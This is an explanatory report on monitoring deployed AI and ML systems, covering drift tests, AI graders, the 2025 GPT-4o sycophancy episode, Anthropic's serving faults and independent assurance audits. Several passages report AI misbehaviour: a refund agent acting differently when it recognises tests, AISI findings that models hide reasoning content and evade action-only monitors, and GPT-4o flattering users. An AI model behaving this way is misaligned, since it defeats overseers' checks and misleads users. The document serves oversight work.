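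ADWIN (adaptive windowing) does not need a normal error rate set in advance. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it at many points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. For example, if the window holds 5,000 results, with 5% errors in the first 4,000 and 12% in the last 1,000, ADWIN would discard the first 4,000 and compare later results with the 12% rate. This suits an engineer who wants a model to adapt, but an auditor also needs a fixed baseline, such as January's error rate, because ADWIN's point of comparison moves.

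Each daily look at an ordinary test is another chance of a false alarm, just as each fresh sample would give ACME's leak check another chance to pass by luck. Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of a false alarm over all looks together. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on such a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which raises an alarm when

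*L* > *U* + tolerance

*U* is an upper bound on the model's error under normal conditions. *L* is a lower bound on its average error since monitoring began, and it holds at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. If the bank found 5% errors in 2,000 readings in January, one standard formula gives *U* = 5% + √(ln(20)/4,000), or 7.7%, at 95% confidence. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the bank gets an alarm only when it is confident that the average error is above 9.7%.

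*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) points out that this approach needs no assumption about what kind of shift occurs. Its weakness is that it tracks the average since launch, which is slow to reflect recent changes. If the payslip model runs for 300 days at 5% and then deteriorates to 8%, that average takes another 600 days to reach 7%, however good the statistics are. The bank could restart the count each quarter, but every restart would add a new chance of a false alarm.

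*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks the current error instead, using a method called testing by betting. In a simple version, the monitor starts with €1 of imaginary money and bets that the error rate is above 5%. Each wrong reading multiplies the money by 1.95, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.95. At exactly 5% errors the bet is fair (0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1), so the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. At 10% errors, the money typically reaches €20 after about 150 readings. The paper notes that no such method can guarantee much about the future when a shift can be of any kind.

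### A hundred features a day

The credit model might use 100 features. If the bank tests each one daily at the 5% level, it will get five false alarms a day on average. If the features are independent, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With that many false alarms, staff will stop reading them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at the 0.05% level, and false alarms occur on at most about one day in 20. But each test becomes less sensitive. With 200 recent applicants and a baseline of 10,000, the gap that triggers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test grows from about 10 points to 14.5, so the 15-point change in debts would barely trigger it. The bank would still get up to 18 false alarms a year.

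Running fewer tests often works better. The bank could test the model's estimates every day, since they combine all the features according to their influence, and check individual features only when the estimates shift. It could also require several days in a row above the limit, as in ACME's report. But if each day's figure covers the past month, consecutive days share most of their data, so three days above the limit are hardly stronger evidence than one.

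*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found that researchers who judge a drift detector by the accuracy of the model it monitors may favour one that raises many false alarms. If every alarm leads to an update, a detector that constantly raises alarms keeps the model up to date, but a company has to pay for those updates and check each new version.

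### When the right answer comes late

The payslip model is unusually easy to check because employees can see the right answer on the same day. The credit model predicts defaults over a year, so auditors can fully measure its accuracy only on decisions that are at least a year old. *DriftGuard* (2026) found a similar trade-off over a shorter period in supply-chain forecasting. A detector based on forecast errors took 12 days to confirm drift, while statistical tests took six days but raised more false alarms.

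The bank can shorten the wait by tracking an early sign, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first 90 days, and comparing it with earlier borrowers at the same point in their loans. It never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid, so the repayment data will look fine even if the model begins to turn away good customers. Lending to a small random sample of applicants just above the limit would reveal this, though the bank will lose money on some of those loans.

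Several methods estimate accuracy without new outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one called importance weighting, which recalculates past performance after weighting the old cases to match the current mix. Suppose the model was wrong for 4% of low-debt applicants and 15% of high-debt ones, or 6.2% overall when 20% of applicants had high debt. If 40% now do, the estimated error rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 15% = 8.4%. Other methods use the model's confidence or train a second model to predict the first one's performance.

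These methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. In the concept drift row of the first table, the mix is the same as at training, so importance weighting would give the old 6.2%. A method that relied on the model's own estimates would predict 8% defaults instead of the actual 12%. These methods can therefore help estimate the probable effect of known data drift, but their results aren't evidence that no concept drift has occurred.

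A few true labels (correct answers) help a great deal in estimating a model's error rate. Zhang and colleagues combine them with many labels supplied by another model, and use the true labels to correct that model's mistakes. Suppose the supplied labels give an error rate of 6%. On the cases that also have true labels, the supplied labels give 7%, but the real error rate is 9%. The supplied labels therefore underestimate the error rate by two points, so the corrected estimate is 8%.

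One experiment tested an image classifier on pictures with gradually increasing noise. Each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures. The running error crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the test with true labels alone at about step 800, while a method without true labels raised none in the period. The gain over true labels alone is modest, and the experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which most auditors would find high. The true labels also arrived immediately, unlike the bank's.

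### What happened to models in use

Some of the best evidence on drift comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses an algorithm to score more than five million patients by their risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated 27.8 million yearly scores for 7.2 million veterans with the algorithm's original formula and compared them with outcomes from 2017 to 2021.

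Of the 10% of veterans whom the algorithm scored as highest-risk, 18.3% went to hospital or died in the first year of the study, compared with 14.3% in the last. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this decline added 18,288 false positives, veterans ranked as high-risk who neither went to hospital nor died. Almost all of the decline coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, and they found no significant drift before it.

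A dashboard showing overall accuracy would not have shown this change. In the first year, 1.82% of patients were true positives and 88.05% were true negatives, for an accuracy of 89.87%. In the last year, the figures were 1.42% and 88.45%, which also add up to 89.87%. The AUC, the probability that the algorithm ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, also stayed stable.

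The drift seems to come mostly from label shift. The share of patients with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the high-risk group stayed at 10% of patients by definition. In the first year, the algorithm put 48.4% of the patients with the outcome in that group. If that proportion had held, the lower outcome rate alone would have cut the share of high-risk patients with the outcome from 18.3% to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also found marked changes in 19 inputs, such as office visits and blood tests, but retraining the algorithm without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift. The meaning of the outcome may also have changed, because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic whether or not they were ill.

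In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring a model without outcome data, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They applied the MMD test to the model's outputs rather than its 91 inputs, and simulated deployment by moving a 14-day window through past data.

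The test detected differences between types of hospital and between patients from different places, such as nursing homes. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, which coincided with a fall of 0.12 in the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to detect heart damage, or over the pandemic period as a whole. During the pandemic, it detected a shift only in April 2020, in the first wave, so a quarterly comparison might have averaged it out.

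Subasri and colleagues then updated the model when the test detected a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and much better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The reported gain in AUC over the unchanged model is 0.44, which is surprisingly large when guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the simulation, they tuned the alarm level, the sample size and the amount of recent data, and they warn that other hospitals would have to find their own settings.

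Retraining doesn't always restore a model's original performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud-detection models over four periods. The models' F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds found, fell by 24% to 30%. Retrained models scored only 6.4% to 9.5% better than the original models and kept declining. In *DriftGuard*, severe drift raised the forecast error from 4.8% to 21.7%, and retraining reduced it to 9.8%, about twice the original level.

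Since updates cost money and may help less than expected, the bank has to choose when to make them. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Their best policy did nothing after slight drift, adjusted the probabilities after moderate drift only if they had become unreliable, and retrained the model after severe drift. It cost about 73% less than retraining every year, but the model ranked borrowers modestly worse. The saving depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as adjusting the probabilities. They also chose the drift limits after trying many combinations on the same loans, so a bank choosing its limits in advance would probably do worse.

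### Alarms without harm

Critics of drift monitoring argue that its alarms are only weakly related to whether a model is failing. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) provide some of the strongest evidence for this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran two models on the altered images. One monitor applied a kernel test to each model's internal representation of the images, which is the list of numbers from which the model calculates its answers. A second monitor used only the answers.

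Badea and colleagues found that a monitor of models' representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while a monitor of their answers did so in 52%. They then changed the representations in directions that don't affect the models' final calculation, so every answer stayed the same to 13 decimal places. The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the answer monitor never did. The representation signals predicted the increase in the models' probability error no better than a simple average from other kinds of alteration, but three signals based on the answers predicted it better.

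That only partly supports monitoring outputs. When Badea and colleagues measured harm by how well the models ranked patients, a representation signal did better. Both models were also weak, with average AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set before the experiment, though two better models reproduced the result with the harmless changes. An answer monitor also misses concept drift, as in the first table, because concept drift leaves the answers unchanged.

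In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, although the classifier's average AUC hardly changed. They still consider the alarm useful, because a hospital can use it to decide when to pay doctors to label new images and measure performance again. However, the test needs a lot of data. When they increased the share of male patients, it detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images but never detected any increase with 500. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 images.

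Averages can also hide harm to a small group, and sometimes nobody recorded who belongs to it. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an eye-screening algorithm that passes its trials on varied patients but is then used mainly in hospitals with poorer cameras. If the records don't mention the camera, a monitor that compares recorded patient details can't check for this change.

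The objection is right about what an alarm proves, and it counts against ETSI's example, in which a PSI above 0.20 is enough to change the conformity status. But it doesn't justify switching the monitors off, because for a model like the bank's they give the only warning for months. The bank would do better to investigate when a drift alarm goes off and use measured errors to decide the status. It should check the data feed first, because a broken supplier file is common and quick to rule out, and then turn to fresh labels.

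As with ACME's leak rate, the sample has to be large enough. Eight errors in 100 payslip readings would still be consistent with the normal 5%, but 32 in 400 would show that the model had got worse. The bank can't yet check the credit model against next year's defaults, but it could widen the range of scores that a loan officer has to review until the early payment figures arrive.

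## Detecting changes and failures in language models and agents

The retailer's refund agent is harder to monitor than the bank's credit model. The credit model produces a number, and within a few years each borrower has either repaid or defaulted. The agent writes text, which doesn't sort naturally into bins for a stability index, and often no later event shows whether a reply was right. Two very different replies to an unhappy customer can both be good, and a polite, fluent one can cite a refund policy that doesn't exist.

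Quality can also fall while every input looks normal. When the engineer exempted business customers from approval on 5 May, customers kept sending the same kinds of claims, so a test of the inputs would have shown no drift. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such failures with ordinary software defects, which usually have explicit symptoms. It lists refreshed search indexes and configuration changes among the sources of drift, and neither would show up in customers' messages.

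Agents are even harder to check, because the last message may look fine when the agent called the payment tool twice earlier in the run. The retailer therefore has to check whole runs.

### Test sets, embeddings and complaints

The simplest check is a fixed test set, which the operator reruns on a schedule and after every change. The retailer could take 500 past claims, have experienced employees agree on the right decision for each, and run the agent on them every night with a simulated payment tool. Software can check many of the results without judging the prose, such as whether the agent held a €740 claim for approval.

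Suppose the old version of an agent passes 460 test cases and the new one passes 450. The agent's answers vary from run to run, so some cases will flip even if nothing has changed. If 12 cases went from pass to fail and two went the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If 25 went from pass to fail and 15 went the other way, the net loss is still ten, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

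A fixed set of test claims can reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include. It also goes out of date as customers and products change, so the retailer needs to add recent claims and keep the old ones for comparison.

Embeddings allow a rough check on live text. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retailer could measure how far each new claim lies from past claims, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a way to spot attacks, or run the kernel test on a whole week's claims. Such checks would probably reveal a wave of complaints about a new product, but they are much less likely to reveal that the agent now writes "€74" where it should write "€740", since the wording is otherwise identical.

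Customers provide another signal when they complain, rephrase a question or ask to speak to a person. These signals can reveal problems that nobody tested for, but customers rarely complain about errors in their favor, such as a mistaken refund.

### Trying a new version on live requests

In shadow mode, the new version receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. The retailer can compare the two versions' decisions on the same claims without risking money, if the new version's payment tool is a dummy. The comparison gets weaker as a conversation goes on. If the new version asks for a photo and the old one doesn't, the customer never sends the photo, and the retailer can only guess what the new version would have done next.

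A staged release avoids this by giving the new version to a small share of customers. If the new version received 5% of the retailer's 20,000 daily requests, it would handle 1,000 a day. If the true failure rate rose from 2% to 3%, the retailer would need to grade about 3,800 conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The new version would take nearly four days to handle that many. The retailer should wait for the full sample before deciding, or use a sequential test that allows daily checks.

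Four days may not be long enough to catch rare failures. If the new version pays without approval once in 10,000 requests, 4,000 requests have only about a 33% chance of including such a payment. The retailer should therefore test the €500 rule directly, with claims written for that purpose.

### Correcting an AI grader

People can't read 20,000 conversations a day, so operators often have a second language model grade them against written instructions. The grader makes mistakes, so the failure rate it reports can be too high or too low. To correct that rate, the operator needs a calibration set, a collection of conversations that both people and the grader have judged.

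Suppose the retailer's employees label 400 past conversations and find 100 bad and 300 good. The grader flags 80 of the bad ones, so it catches a share *s* of 80%, and it flags 12 of the good ones, so its false-alarm rate *f* is 4%. It then grades 10,000 conversations from June and flags 800, or 8%. Rearranging the formula for ACME's scanner gives the true rate:

*t* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (8% − 4%) / (80% − 4%) = 5.3%

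Nearly half of the 800 flags are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating a 95% confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the 10,000 grades and the 400 labels. Here, that interval is 1.9% to 7.9%. In the paper's simulations, such intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

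Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the 300 good conversations. If the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 4%, the same 8% would imply a failure rate of only 2.7%. Grading a million conversations instead of 10,000 would narrow the interval only from about ±3.0 points to ±2.9. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that more automated grades can't remove uncertainty about the grader.

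If the employees had ignored the grader and labelled 400 random conversations from June, the interval would have been narrower, at about ±2.2 points. Lee and colleagues found the same with seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark on which people choose between two models' answers. For the same number of human labels, the labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the labels combined with any of the graders. A grader did better on an easier benchmark. By their formula, when 5% of answers are bad, a grader has to judge about 96% of the good answers and 96% of the bad ones correctly before using it gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

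The grader becomes worthwhile when the retailer can reuse the 400 labels every week. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the grader's own error rates don't. Drift monitoring uses a simpler correction that adds the average gap between true and supplied labels, and this can be far off when the failure rate changes. In the calibration set, people found 25% bad and the grader flagged 23%. Adding that two-point gap to the 8% the grader flagged in June gives 10%, almost twice the estimate from Lee and colleagues' correction.

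However, the grader's error rates may change. If a new version of the agent writes more confidently, the grader may miss more of its mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that calibration shared between models can fail and small or unrepresentative calibration sets make the corrected figures unstable. The retailer should collect new labels after any major change to the agent or the grader.

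The choice of bad examples also matters. A random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about 21 bad ones, so the retailer would have to look for more, probably among complaints. The 80% would then describe failures that customers noticed, and the grader may miss a larger share of the others. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, faced a similar problem when it used an AI monitor to look for models that cheated in its tests. It checked the monitor against cases people had found by hand, and reported its results as a lower bound because the monitor might have missed some cheating.

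### When the model recognises a test

Scheduled tests are reliable only if the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of real claims, but recognises 90% of test claims as tests and follows the rule in all of those. A test with 1,000 claims would then find about two breaches instead of 20. A test with 100,000 claims would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be about 0.2% instead of 2%.

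The retailer can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by using real past claims, with their spelling mistakes and missing order numbers, and mixing them into live traffic. It should also compare the agent's failure rate in tests with its failure rate in graded live conversations. A large gap might mean that the agent recognises tests, or just that the test claims are easier.

Monitoring live behaviour is the natural fallback, but it is also becoming less reliable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (AISI, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and examines how oversight could degrade. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December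 2026) reports measurements from AISI's tests of models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. In simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can do), they were also more likely than earlier models to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use, but it still considers monitoring useful.

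The retailer shouldn't rely on a grader that reads the refund agent's written reasoning, since the agent may leave out what matters. The bank's list of payments and the approval queue don't depend on the agent's account of its own actions.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

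OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing a model update. The automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

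The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it also relied on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and a model that learns to please users will probably do well on those measures.

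OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), pointed out that the company's specification for its models already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Nobody had turned that section into a test that could block a release. OpenAI said it would add one, and that it would block future releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence was only qualitative.

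### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic hadn't changed its models when users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the reports to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models:

| Fault | Began | What happened | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 4 September |
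| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

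A fault that misroutes 0.8% of requests is very hard to find with an ordinary test set. Suppose a model passes 90% of 1,000 questions, and a misrouted question is 20 percentage points less likely to pass. The fault then lowers the score by 0.16 points, while chance alone commonly moves it by nearly two points in either direction. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points. The test might detect that drop, but only if its questions were routed the same way as customers' requests.

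The compiler fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Anthropic added a workaround, which engineers removed in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a faster, approximate method of ranking tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model settings, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

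Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to small groups. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer still passes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routing change.

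Users' reports led Anthropic to start investigating in late August, and specific examples in those reports helped it tell the faults apart. The public incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

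### Another three changes in 2026

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026, this time because of changes to the product around the model, which Anthropic describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster, then reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug cleared it again at every later turn in the session, so the agent seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

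The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Anthropic released it on 16 April after several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

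Claude's API was unaffected, so a customer who tested only the API would have found no problem. Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first. Many were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning error in most sessions. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

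Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually, with a waiting period to see whether problems appear. The retailer could do the same for its own prompt, which would have been especially useful on 5 May.

### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked at the wider field in its report AI 800-4, published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column are for the refund agent:

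| Category | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of correct refund decisions |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed calls to the order database |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | How often customers ask for a person |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Claims that contain hidden instructions |
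| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Payments above €500 without approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Differences in refunds between groups of customers |

Participants said they had trouble telling when drift had made a model out of date. They also lacked agreed baselines and good sets of correct answers. Correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Participants also described logs scattered across many machines and services. One paper in the review notes that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant.

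The incentive problems may be the hardest to fix. Participants said customers have to want monitoring before suppliers will build it, that competition rewards speed, and that companies gain little from reporting incidents. Much of the relevant information is also secret. One participant asked why anyone should trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

Rao and colleagues collected these views but didn't test any monitoring methods. How often a topic came up reflects what practitioners were thinking about and doesn't measure how often that topic causes failures. For instance, human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. The models have also changed since mid-2025, though nothing in AISI's December findings suggests that monitoring has become easier.

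### From alarm to action

Participants in the NIST workshops also said that the plan for responding to an anomaly found by monitoring is often unclear. An operator can settle much of this in advance by deciding who receives each alarm, who may stop the system and which failures justify stopping it.

The first step is triage, a quick assessment of whether the alarm is real, how serious the problem is and whether harm is continuing. If the refund agent is paying large claims without approval, the retailer should send every refund to an employee for approval without waiting to find the cause. If the only sign is a small rise in the share of conversations the grader marks as failures, someone should first read 50 of the flagged conversations and check whether the grader has changed.

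Next, the retailer should compare the manifests from before and after the failures began. On 5 May the difference was one sentence in the prompt. When several changes are in progress, as they were at Anthropic, engineers may have to undo them one at a time in a test copy.

The retailer needs to save evidence before it repairs anything, because restarting a server can erase temporary files and settings that nobody recorded elsewhere. The evidence includes the faulty version's manifest and all the files it lists, the affected runs, the grader's results and the alarm. The retailer should also suspend routine deletion and send a new checkpoint to its witnesses.

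A rollback restores an earlier version that worked. The retailer has to restore the model together with its matching prompt, search index, tools and filters, and test the combination, because the order database may have changed since then. A rollback may be impossible if the model's provider has retired the old version. A quick change to the prompt, like OpenAI's on the Sunday night, can limit the damage in the meantime, but it creates another version that needs its own manifest and tests.

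A rollback doesn't recover money the agent has already paid. The retailer can find the affected claims by searching the log for every payment made under manifest c271, then add some to the fixed test set.

Developers must also report some incidents to the authorities by a deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also requires annual audits, takes effect at the start of 2027.

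These state laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so the quality problems at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have counted. The retailer doesn't develop such models.

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so the bank might have to report a credit model that illegally turned people down because of their ethnicity.

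These reporting periods generally start when the company discovers or becomes aware of the incident, so it should record when each alarm arrived and who read it. A 72-hour deadline leaves little time if engineers first have to piece together one agent's run from logs on five different systems.

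## How an independent assurance review is carried out

The retailer can run nearly all of these checks itself, so they offer little assurance to anyone who doubts the retailer. Suppose the insurer that covers the retailer's payment losses wants to know whether the €500 rule works before it renews the policy. The insurer can't search the audit log, so it asks for a report by an outside auditor. The review covers 1 July to 30 September. The bank's list shows 3,000 payments of more than €500 to customers in that period.

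The auditor follows *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. Professionals who are not accountants can also use it if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control.

### Agreeing on the claim

The retailer states that no payment above €500 left its account in those three months without prior approval from an authorised employee. The auditor needs criteria for judging this statement. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to the report's readers. A definition of "payment" that left out goodwill credits would be incomplete. A definition of "approval" that didn't specify whether the employee had to open the claim would be unreliable, because two auditors could judge the same case differently.

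BABL AI, which audits AI systems, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the accounting profession has already worked out how to make auditors independent and their reports credible, and that the hard part is deciding what to assess AI against. The €500 rule is an easy case, but if the retailer claimed that its agent treats customers fairly, the auditor would have to find or write criteria for fairness before testing anything.

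The auditor must also expect to get the necessary evidence. If the retailer refuses in advance to let the bank share its list, and the auditor believes this would rule out any conclusion, the auditor has to decline the engagement. Otherwise, the two sides sign an engagement letter setting out the terms. The retailer can't later narrow the claim to "refunds" just because the auditor has found unapproved goodwill credits. A change needs a reasonable justification, and the auditor may not disregard evidence gathered before the change.

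If an accounting firm needs an outside expert on language models, it has to assess the expert's competence and objectivity and understand enough of the field to judge the work. The firm remains fully responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on using such experts, effective 15 December 2026.

### Limited or reasonable assurance

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The conclusion is worded positively, for example that the retailer's claim is correct in all material respects. "Material" means serious enough to affect the decisions of readers such as the insurer.

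For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk than for reasonable assurance. The auditor states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention that suggests the claim is materially wrong. The report must also warn readers that the level of assurance is substantially lower.

A limited review of the €500 rule might consist of interviews, a comparison of monthly totals and a check of a few cases. It would have revealed the unapproved goodwill credits in March only if the payment totals had come from the bank. Even in a limited review, reviewers have to investigate further if something suggests a material error.

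ISAE 3000 doesn't attach a percentage to either limited or reasonable assurance. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), points out that nobody can offer absolute assurance because the risk never falls to zero.

### Access and the test of design

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor may need into four types. For the refund rule, structural information includes the organisation chart, and procedural information includes the written approval procedure. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records, and technical information comes from the log, the manifest and the code.

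Without operational information, the auditor can assess a control's design but not its operating effectiveness. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Technical information is the most sensitive, but operators can limit access to it rather than refuse access entirely. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluation group Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to two models' internal reasoning. If an operator can't provide technical access even with safeguards, Gomez and colleagues think internal auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing access affects their conclusions.

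The test of design asks whether the control would prevent an unapproved payment if everyone and everything worked as intended. For reasonable assurance, IAASB requires more than asking the staff responsible. The auditor could follow one claim from the customer's message to the bank, then try to break the rule in a test copy:

- Request €740 without an approval code.
- Request €740 with a code that another payment has already used.
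- Request €7,400 with a code issued for €740.
- Split a €900 refund into two payments of €450.

Suppose the software blocks the first three attempts but allows a payment that has been split into smaller ones. The claim being tested covers only single payments above €500, so it could still be true, but the insurer would want to know about the gap. The auditor searches the log for customers who received several smaller payments for one insurance claim, finds none in the period, and recommends applying the limit to the total paid on each insurance claim.

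### Testing 59 payments

To find out whether the control worked throughout the three months, the auditor draws 59 payments at random from the bank's list, since the log may be incomplete. For each payment, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Find the matching run in the log and check its inclusion proof against a checkpoint that the witnesses signed at the time.
2. Apply the €500 rule to the original claim and confirm that the software should have held the payment.
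3. Check that the approval came before the payment, covered the full amount and came from an employee who had the authority that day.
4. Read the claim and check that the employee opened it before approving.

A payment with no log entry counts as an exception, meaning that the control failed or the evidence is missing. The auditor must not replace it with an easier case.

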